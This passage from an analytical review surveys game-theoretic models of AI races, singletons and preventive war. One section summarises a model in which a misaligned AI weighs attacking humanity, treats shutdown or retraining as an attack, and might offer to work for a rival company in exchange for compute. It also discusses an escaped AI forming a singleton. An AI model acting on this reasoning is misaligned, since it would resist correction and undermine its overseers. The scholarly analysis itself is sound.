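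Weaker agents may not be able to stop a leader by joining forces. In the blog post's simulation, eight allies claim resources as a bloc against one slightly stronger agent. The bloc gets 88% of the pool but divides it equally, so each ally has 11% and the lone agent has 12%. The lone agent therefore grows faster than any ally and crosses the threshold first. In the manuscript, the outcome depends on $\alpha$, and with Langley's default settings it changes at a critical value of about 0.64.

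At $\alpha = 1$, the value the post's figures imply, such a coalition is better described as irrelevant than as self-defeating, the post's term. When members claim resources together and divide them in proportion to capability, each gets exactly the share it would have had alone. This may also explain why the leader in the post took the same average time, 10.09 units, to get ten times as far ahead under full cooperation, rational cooperation and no cooperation. The identical times suggest that this form of cooperation changed nothing, so they are only weak evidence that cooperation in general would fail.

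The allies lose because they don't pool their resources after winning them. A joint laboratory with the whole 88% would have more than seven times the lone agent's resources. If two allies of size 1.0 merge into a single agent of size 2.0, the ceiling formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ limits a rival of size 1.1 to a maximum size of 2.4.

ninjahawk accepts that a true merger would work, but replies that the merged agent is then the new singleton. That follows only if a joint laboratory means a joint will. Eight governments could fund one laboratory and each keep a veto over what it does, and the model would represent them as one agent. The model also leaves out the cheapest form of pooling, which is to share discoveries. If one ally finds a better algorithm, all eight can run it on their own hardware. Whether rivals would agree to share is a strategic question, and the model's agents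 don't make strategic choices.

### Noise and newcomers

The post also reports 300 simulations at each of several levels of random noise. With almost no noise the initial leader always won, and at the highest level it won 47% of the time, about as often as in a coin toss. In every run, one agent became dominant. Langley concluded in the post that noise affects who wins but never prevents a winner, but withdrew that claim in the manuscript.

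A large gap between two agents at one moment doesn't by itself show that the leader will stay ahead. Suppose two equal agents gain or lose random percentages independently of each other, and the larger has no tendency to grow faster. The logarithm of their ratio then follows a random walk, which eventually passes any level in either direction. One agent will at some point be ten times as capable as the other, and later the positions will reverse. Noise can't reverse the lead once the leader's capability is close to infinity, because no time is left, but this again depends on the threshold.

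Newcomers can also threaten a leader. In the simulations with random arrivals, the established leader survived in 99% of runs when one newcomer arrived every 100 time units on average, in 88% when one arrived every four units, and in 48% when one arrived every unit. About three time units after the threshold, a newcomer would need a million times the leader's original capability to compete. But real newcomers don't have to start from nothing, because they can copy existing models. An open model only months behind the frontier gives them most of the leader's past progress.

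### What the data can test

Langley compared the model with data on AI progress up to May 2026. If growth is faster than exponential, the logarithm of capability curves upwards over time. Langley estimated the curvature of the logarithm of training compute between 2012 and 2026 at +0.005, with an interval from −0.010 to +0.021. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with steady exponential growth and with slight acceleration or slowing. None of the five benchmarks Langley examined showed significant acceleration either.

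These are fair tests of whether an explosion is already visible in such data, but they provide little evidence about $\beta$. Developers buy training compute, and its growth depends on how much investors will pay. That growth also shows that the pool isn't fixed. A growing pool would speed up all the agents equally, which would change the timing in the model but not the followers' ceilings.

Benchmarks have a different problem, because their scores can't go above 100%. A model that has risen from 50% to 90% can gain at most ten more points, even if its ability is improving faster than ever.

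METR's time horizons largely avoid that ceiling. A model's horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a professional. GPT-4's was about four minutes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which Langley cites, fits an S-shaped curve to these data instead of an exponential. It suggests that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, and that better reasoning then sustained progress for a while. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a curve fitted before the bend can't reliably show where the bend will be.

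Later evidence doesn't show the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced METR's plot in October, and the plot still showed an exponential increase, though the paper goes on to criticise it and fit other models. OpenAI's figures for research tasks, which doubled between March and October, also extend beyond Langley's cut-off, but two data points aren't enough to tell whether progress is accelerating.

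If time horizons are a good measure of $S$, steady exponential growth suggests that $\beta$ is near zero. That would count against an explosion already being under way, but not against a runaway leader, because any positive $\alpha$ would then be enough for the leader to pull away. $\alpha$ is therefore the most important number to measure, and neither compute totals nor benchmark scores measure it. A better test would be whether developers that move ahead in capability then gain a larger share of the world's computing power. The results would need careful interpretation, since a larger share also helps a developer move ahead.

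### Is the winner a singleton?

The second assumption is a version of claim (a), that agents with most final goals seek power. Langley assumes it to derive a version of claim (b), that one party can get arbitrarily far ahead, so the result isn't evidence for (a). Yudkowsky set the question of goals aside and asked only how fast an agent could improve if it wanted to. Langley's sharing rule combines wanting resources with getting them. A very capable developer might want more chips but fail to get them because the manufacturer prefers to have several customers or because a government restricts sales. A low $\alpha$ could represent such obstacles, but the model includes no reason for it to stay low.

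The model's "singleton" is an agent whose capability grows without limit relative to everyone else's. Bostrom's definition requires control of the world order, which a large gap in capability doesn't guarantee. In the last column of the table above, the follower ends up hundreds of times as capable as it was at the start. If it started as a nuclear-armed state, it may still be able to destroy the leader's cities, whatever the ratio between them. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could also form without a gap, if two equal powers agreed to set up a common government.

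## Races between developers

In the growth models, a developer's speed follows from its size or its share of resources. Real developers choose their speed, and they can often go faster by doing less testing and safety research. How much a developer gains from this depends on what its rivals do, so the choice is a game. Models of this game mostly leave out growth and focus on how much danger the competitors accept in order to win.

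### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and the team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, since its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

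A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The range $\mu$ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If $\mu$ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, and dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If $\mu$ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and no team takes any precautions in the only equilibrium.

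If two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows how capable either of them is, both choose $s = 0.5$ in equilibrium. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team alone cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. If it instead raised its safety to 0.6, its expected payoff would fall to 0.243. If both teams took every precaution, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5.

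More generally, a team that gives up a small amount of safety $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. It also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or when $s = 1$, if the formula gives more than that. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely, and a wider spread of capability makes it less likely.

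### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals $\Delta/e$, capped at 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up and $e$ is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3.

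The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. It is also more plausible than it sounds, because a developer can know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. Whether publishing everyone's capability increases the danger depends on the spread of capabilities, $\mu$, and the level of enmity, $e$. At full enmity, publishing makes no difference up to $\mu = 1$ and increases the danger above that. At lower enmity, it reduces the danger when capabilities are close together and increases it when they are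 spread out.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. As $\mu$ grows, races in which every team is weak become rare much faster than close finishes do.

The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that gives the weaker of two states some chance of winning. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise, public information mainly reduces competition, because states discover that they are far apart. Their historical example is the atomic bomb,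 which the United States pressed ahead with partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### Race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states have only two choices. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so $s = 1$. A state that races has $s = 0.85$, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If both make the same choice, the state that is ahead wins with probability

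$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With no lead the chance is 50%. A lead equal to the uncertainty gives 73%, and a lead twice as large gives 88%. Racing against a state that pauses adds 0.15 to the racer's position, so if the two are otherwise equal and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the racer wins 82% of the time.

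A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1 - W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states $C$. With $W = 1$ and $C = 1$, the payoffs to one of two equal states are:

| | Other state pauses | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **Race** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

For example, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, so its expected payoff is 0.57. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if neither raced.

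The next table changes $W$ and the chance of catastrophe, and keeps $C$ at 1 and the lone racer's chance of winning at 82%.

| W | Chance of catastrophe if a racer wins | Both pause | Lone racer | Lone pauser | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Both race or both pause |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | Both pause |
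| 1 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.05 | Both race or both pause |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.25 | Both pause |

Halving the winner's advantage makes a mutual pause stable, because a state can no longer gain by breaking it. But it doesn't end a race that has already started, since a state that stops alone still gets less than one that continues. Ending the race requires $W$ to fall to about 0.2. As the chance of catastrophe rises, a mutual pause becomes stable at about 19%, but a mutual race remains stable until about 47%.

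Roussel and colleagues assume that a state moves faster when it drops more precautions, so more dangerous shortcuts can make a race harder to leave. In their model, a state that accepts a 30% risk wins 95% of the time against one that pauses, and a mutual race stays stable until $C$ reaches about 21. At a 15% risk, it stays stable only until $C$ reaches 8.9.

They focus on $C$ itself. With equal states, $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, their formulas imply that racing is the only equilibrium when $C$ is below 1.6, and pausing is the only one when $C$ is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. Self-interest therefore favours a moratorium when states think that losing control would be much worse than losing the race, when winning brings only a moderate advantage, and when no state can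 be confident of winning.

A large lead can result in one state pausing while the other races. Suppose one is ahead by twice the uncertainty and $C$ is 2. The leader pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this pattern. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move.

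Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their examples are good evidence of the direction of opinion, but don't show how close governments are to any of the thresholds.

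A bigger problem is that when both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety, and collects the prize. The figure of 0.50 is the value of an even chance of winning a very careful race. Under an actual moratorium nobody would get the prize, and the model doesn't include a value for that outcome. If governments value the present situation less than a careful race, a moratorium would be harder to sustain than these thresholds suggest.

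### When rivals can respond

In both of these models, everyone decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ that is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. A firm's profit is $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

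Two firms that are level on the threshold can pace, which means that both advance with it at speed $g$, or they can race. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the rate at which disasters strike is lower than that, both prefer the race. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because its own capability falls behind while its rival's keeps growing. It loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth. These two quantities divide the possible cases:

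| Disaster rate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing; permanent pacing can't last |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing; racing in all circumstances can't last |

(If the danger rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, the figure to use is the constant rate at which racing forever would be worth the same.) With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With $g = 0.9$, they are 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

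The middle case is the main difference from a one-shot race. In the first payoff table above, a state that breaks a mutual pause gains 0.07 and the game ends. Here the other firm sees the break and can respond by racing. In one equilibrium, both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. The loss from that race is enough to deter each firm from racing first.

The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models become visible only after a delay, so a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing is stable only if the delay is less than about 0.61 time units. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

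By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be dangerous. Teams that decide only once can use information about a rival only to set their own precautions, and a close rival is a reason to cut them. Firms that keep deciding can also use it to catch a defector. The outcome also depends on what the firms can see and how far they trust each other. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

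### Where the prize comes from

All of these models assume the benefit of winning or leading instead of deriving it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful, and Roussel and colleagues choose $W$. In the RAND Corporation's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), exactly one of two countries develops the technology, and both countries' payoffs are inputs. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't compete for a single prize, but the formula that makes a lead profitable is also an assumption. The models show how developers would behave if they believed that winning was worth a certain amount. They are not evidence that one party can get arbitrarily far ahead (b) or take lasting control (c).

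That amount matters a great deal, since lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.1 made a pause certain instead of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If people do overestimate the gain, the race rests partly on that mistake, and better information about the prize could slow it down.

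One could try to infer the strength of the prize from how fast developers go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does something like this for three AI labs. He models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the share of computing power that each lab puts into capability research, at the level best for the labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

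Gan separates two reasons for the gap in risk. Each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removing these reasons. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

But Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. The fitted value is how much the contest must matter for that choice to be rational despite the danger. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value fits. This implies that at around 12%, impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses would produce the assumed speed without any contest. The same behaviour could therefore come from labs that see a very large prize and a high risk, or from labs that see a modest risk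 and give the prize little thought.

### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of an American project to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating.

They give three reasons. First, rivals who understand the stakes may attack the project before it is finished. Second, a system able to overwhelm every army would be the worst kind to lose control of, and its makers would be more likely to do so because such a sudden advantage requires progress too fast for control methods to keep up. Third, if the system could be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

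On this view the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the other state did and contradict the text.) A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$ expects $10p$ from restraint and $2p + (1-p)$ from racing. Restraint is better if $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections that are far from perfect would be enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, however, $p$ would have to be above 50%.

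Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, even though this puts humanity at risk. It would hold back if better verification lowered its estimate for China to below 10%.

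Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives what is probably the strongest reply. Let $V$ be the value of the technology, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, $S$ the loser's share of the value, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the harm of a catastrophe to each side. The state that deploys first gets

$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the other gets

$$S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

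The catastrophe term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever $V$ is above $I/((1-2S)\pi)$. With $I = 0.1$, $\pi = 0.85$ and $S = 0$, that threshold is about 0.12, regardless of the size of the catastrophe, $D$. But if $D$ is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when $V$ is above 1.88. When $V$ is between 0.12 and 1.88, states deploy at an expected loss, and this range widens as $D$ increases.

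Tan adds that a state has a further reason to go first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's, and that this reason grows with $D$. Warnings about catastrophe could then speed up the developers who take them most seriously.

The algebra is correct, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that both states wait. In Tan's model $\pi$ rises with the time spent on safety research, so if both delayed, the catastrophe term would be smaller and would no longer cancel. Tan excludes this case by assuming the race is under way and the rival will accelerate by default. Katzke and Futerman ask how states could come to expect restraint from each other. Both arguments can be sound, and which one applies depends on whether a government believes its rival could still stop.

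That belief depends on what inspectors can detect. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a project of this kind currently needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

They count their third danger, the concentration of power inside a country, as a loss to the state, and for most citizens it would be. But a small number of officials and executives decide whether to race, and some of them might see it as a benefit of winning because they expect to be in charge afterwards.

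## Whether a leader takes control: attack, trade and prevention

The race models end when the winner receives a prize, and the growth models end with a ratio between the rivals. For a singleton to form from either outcome, somebody has to act. The leader may attack or bargain, and its rivals may attack before it is ready. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so this step is also a game.

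### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humanity and an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The AI is moderately powerful, which means roughly as capable as people, though it could be much more or less so. It has some chance of defeating humanity but would risk a great deal by trying. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by humans.

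| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into this game. An AI is its owner's property, and a company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that understands this already expects to lose everything it cares about, so the threat of legal penalties won't deter it.

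The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Fighting back must be better than being a passive victim (1,000 against 0), and conquest must be better than peace (5,000 against 3,000). The second comparison is easier to doubt. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, mutual peace would also be an equilibrium, and each side would prefer peace if it thought the other's chance of attacking was below one in three. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game could take this form. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve, so their model doesn't establish that conflict is the default.

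Salib and Goldstein also treat humanity as one player and all AIs as another. Copies of one AI may well act as one player if they have the same goals and can coordinate, but humans are less likely to. Suppose a company gains 100 by shutting down a misaligned system, with a 10% chance of starting a conflict that costs humanity 3,000. If the company bears only 1% of that cost, it expects to gain 97, while humanity as a whole expects to lose 200. Salib and Goldstein discuss this mismatch, but their payoff table leaves it out. Later versions of the game replace humanity with a particular laboratory or state but still have only two players at a time. With three players, an AI could also play one company off against another, for example by offering to work for a competitor in exchange for computing power.

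### Can trade keep the peace?

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might change the game. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans then exploit the AI without destroying it, and the AI gets 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans exploit it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. The two shares add up to the 5,000 that a one-sided attack yields. If an attack yielded 4,000 or less, the arrangement would fail, because no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The right also takes from humans whatever it gives the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep respecting it.

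If one side broke a peace treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, sue for damages and make ordinary contracts that courts can enforce, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

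Contracts are an improvement because they make peace possible, but the game still has a violent equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. To choose trade, each side has to believe that the other wants peace, and how strongly it has to believe this depends on how much trade is worth. If peaceful trade is eventually worth 10,000 to each side, trading is better as long as the chance that the other side attacks at the start is below 83%. If trade is worth only 5,001, that chance has to be below 0.1%.

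Trade deters an attack only if the two sides are patient enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but this holds only if the discount is small enough. Their model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has earned by trading first. If it could keep those earnings, only future trade would deter it, and at least 1,667 exchanges would always have to remain. Peace would then break down if both sides knew when trade would end, which is why Salib and Goldstein require a game with no fixed last round.

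Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. An AI that is a hundred times as good as people at research and ten times as good at repairs gains by doing the research and paying people to do the repairs. Like Thompson's argument about theft, this argument fails if the AI could itself produce more with the land and energy people use. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. Those cities provide only weak evidence about partners whose relative strength may change tenfold in a few years.

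Salib and Goldstein also restrict the model to moderately powerful AIs, which leaves out the case that matters most for claim (c), that a party that is far ahead takes control and keeps it. They write that an AI able to defeat humanity reliably may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. In a footnote, they mention that humans could still threaten to destroy whatever such an AI would want to capture. To work, that threat would have to reduce the value of conquest in their table from 5,000 to below 3,000, and people would have to live with the risk of the destruction being triggered by accident.

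### Attacking before the leader is ready

The payoffs in that game don't change over time, but a side that is falling behind may do best to fight while it still can. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his answer as two main reasons: states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a settlement.

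In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from a deal, but one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it becomes stronger. Suppose an established state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The rising state is about to finish a very powerful AI. The established state would win a war with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.1 next year. War costs the established state 0.1, and the winner takes every remaining prize.

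| Established state | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Accepts the best peaceful offer | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rising state can offer at most all of this year's prize. It will have no reason to offer anything next year, because fighting would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the established state. The established state therefore attacks this year.

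In principle, a different deal would leave both states better off. If the rising state would also lose 0.1 by fighting, it expects only 0.3 from a war now. It could give the established state 1.6 over the two years and keep 0.4. But it would have to hand over at least 0.6 of the 1.6 next year, when nobody could force it to.

The 0.8 can also be read as the share of the prize that the established state would capture, because the two readings are mathematically identical (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture). Under either reading, whether there is a war depends on the size of the shift. If the established state's chance next year were above 0.6, the best peaceful offer would be worth more than 1.5 and there would be no war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power link three kinds of conflict: preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks by a side that gains from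 striking first, and disputes over things that affect later bargaining power. A dispute over advanced chips would be an example of the third kind, because a state that gave some up to settle it would be weaker in the next dispute.

The length of the future matters at least as much. Suppose the prize is available again in each of ten later years instead of one, and a war decides who gets it every year. Even if the established state has only a 20% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 11 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. The best peaceful offer is worth 1 this year and 10 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.9 later, or 1.9 in total, so the state fights even though it will probably lose. Even weak states therefore have a reason to attack early if they believe the winner will rule permanently.

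*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. An important objection is that the rising state in the example can foresee that its project will provoke an attack and leave it with 0.3. It could have done at least as well without the project, so it shouldn't have started. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports a general version of this result by Debs and Monteiro. If a military build-up takes time and everyone can see it, the threat of attack deters it in advance, so war requires uncertainty about whether power is about to shift.

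Suppose the established state can't tell whether its rival has such a project, and that the established state's chance of winning stays at 0.8 if there is none. If the probability of a project is $b$, the best peaceful offer is worth $1.7 - 0.7b$. The established state attacks once $b$ is above about 29%, so it may attack even when there is probably no project. AI development may create a lot of this uncertainty, since a data centre built to serve customers can look much like one built to gain a military advantage. Inspections would help a state with no project avoid an attack, and would also help deter states from starting a project.

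People and AIs may face the same problem. Salib and Goldstein call it a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They argue that contracts avoid the trap because both sides gain from trade. In the example, whether trade prevents an attack depends on how the sides divide that gain. Suppose peaceful trade raises next year's prize from 1 to 3, while a war next year would still be over a prize of 1. If the two sides split the gain from avoiding war equally, the weaker side gets 1.1 next year and 2.1 in total, so it has no reason to attack now. But if the stronger side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weaker side still gets nothing next year and still prefers to fight now. Trade therefore prevents an early attack only if the weaker side expects to keep some bargaining power.

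States could also try to stop the shift without a war. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence, with missiles as a last resort. The paper argues that this could delay such projects but do little more, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make big, visible data centres unnecessary. Sabotage will also become harder as defences improve, which may leave states with only the missiles. A state could also be wrong about what is happening in the building it plans to hit.

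### Is a lead decisive?

The established state's chance of winning fell to 0.1 because the example gave its rival a nearly decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a developer may not get such a lead by reaching a powerful system first. On an illustrative scale of capability, a state with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI, but a state at level 29 might be able to defend itself. There may be no single level that makes its owner dominant, in which case a leader would need a wide gap as well as a high level.

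The paper gives several reasons why a leader may struggle to get far ahead. A follower can steal the leader's model. AI companies are at about level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and they couldn't reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. But a thief still needs the computers to run the stolen model and the skill to improve it. Followers can also sabotage or bomb data centres. And military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons, so a leader has to build them as well as design them.

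The leader would also have to deal with nuclear retaliation. Suppose its opponent has 300 warheads and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving a first strike and reaching its target. The chance that at least one gets through is 95%. To reduce that to 5%, the leader would have to cut each warhead's chance to about 0.017%. A first strike that is 99% effective is therefore far from enough for a leader that can't accept losing a single city.

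The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each warhead would be stopped independently of the others. An AI that could track every submarine, or disable the system that passes on the order to fire, might defeat all the warheads at once. *Against racing to AGI* mentions both possibilities as dangers to nuclear stability. If one side believed, even mistakenly, that the other had such an ability, it could put its own weapons on hair-trigger alert.

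The gap could also become wide. In an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, the leader could gain many levels before its rivals gain one. Diminishing returns to data and computing power wouldn't necessarily prevent this. AI might also improve the leader's security enough to stop theft, although nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

*Against racing to AGI* replies that such an explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state that has lost control has no decisive advantage. This is a good argument against racing but not against expecting a singleton, because the escaped AI could form one itself.

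Both sides can accept that a lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive at today's pace but could be during an explosion. They disagree about how likely an explosion is. Kokotajlo argues that people copy and spy at a human pace. If an explosion happens, the same could be true of the followers' other responses, such as hiding missiles or agreeing on joint action.

### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

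So far, each side has gained by taking something from the other. An agent might seek power without doing this, and the theorems about a single agent can't tell the two cases apart. Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extended POWER, the average of how well an agent could do over many possible goals, to games with several players. A player's POWER is how well it could do, on average, if everyone else kept to their present strategies:

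$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\!\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is player $i$'s goal, $a_i$ is its action, $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies, and $f_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward.

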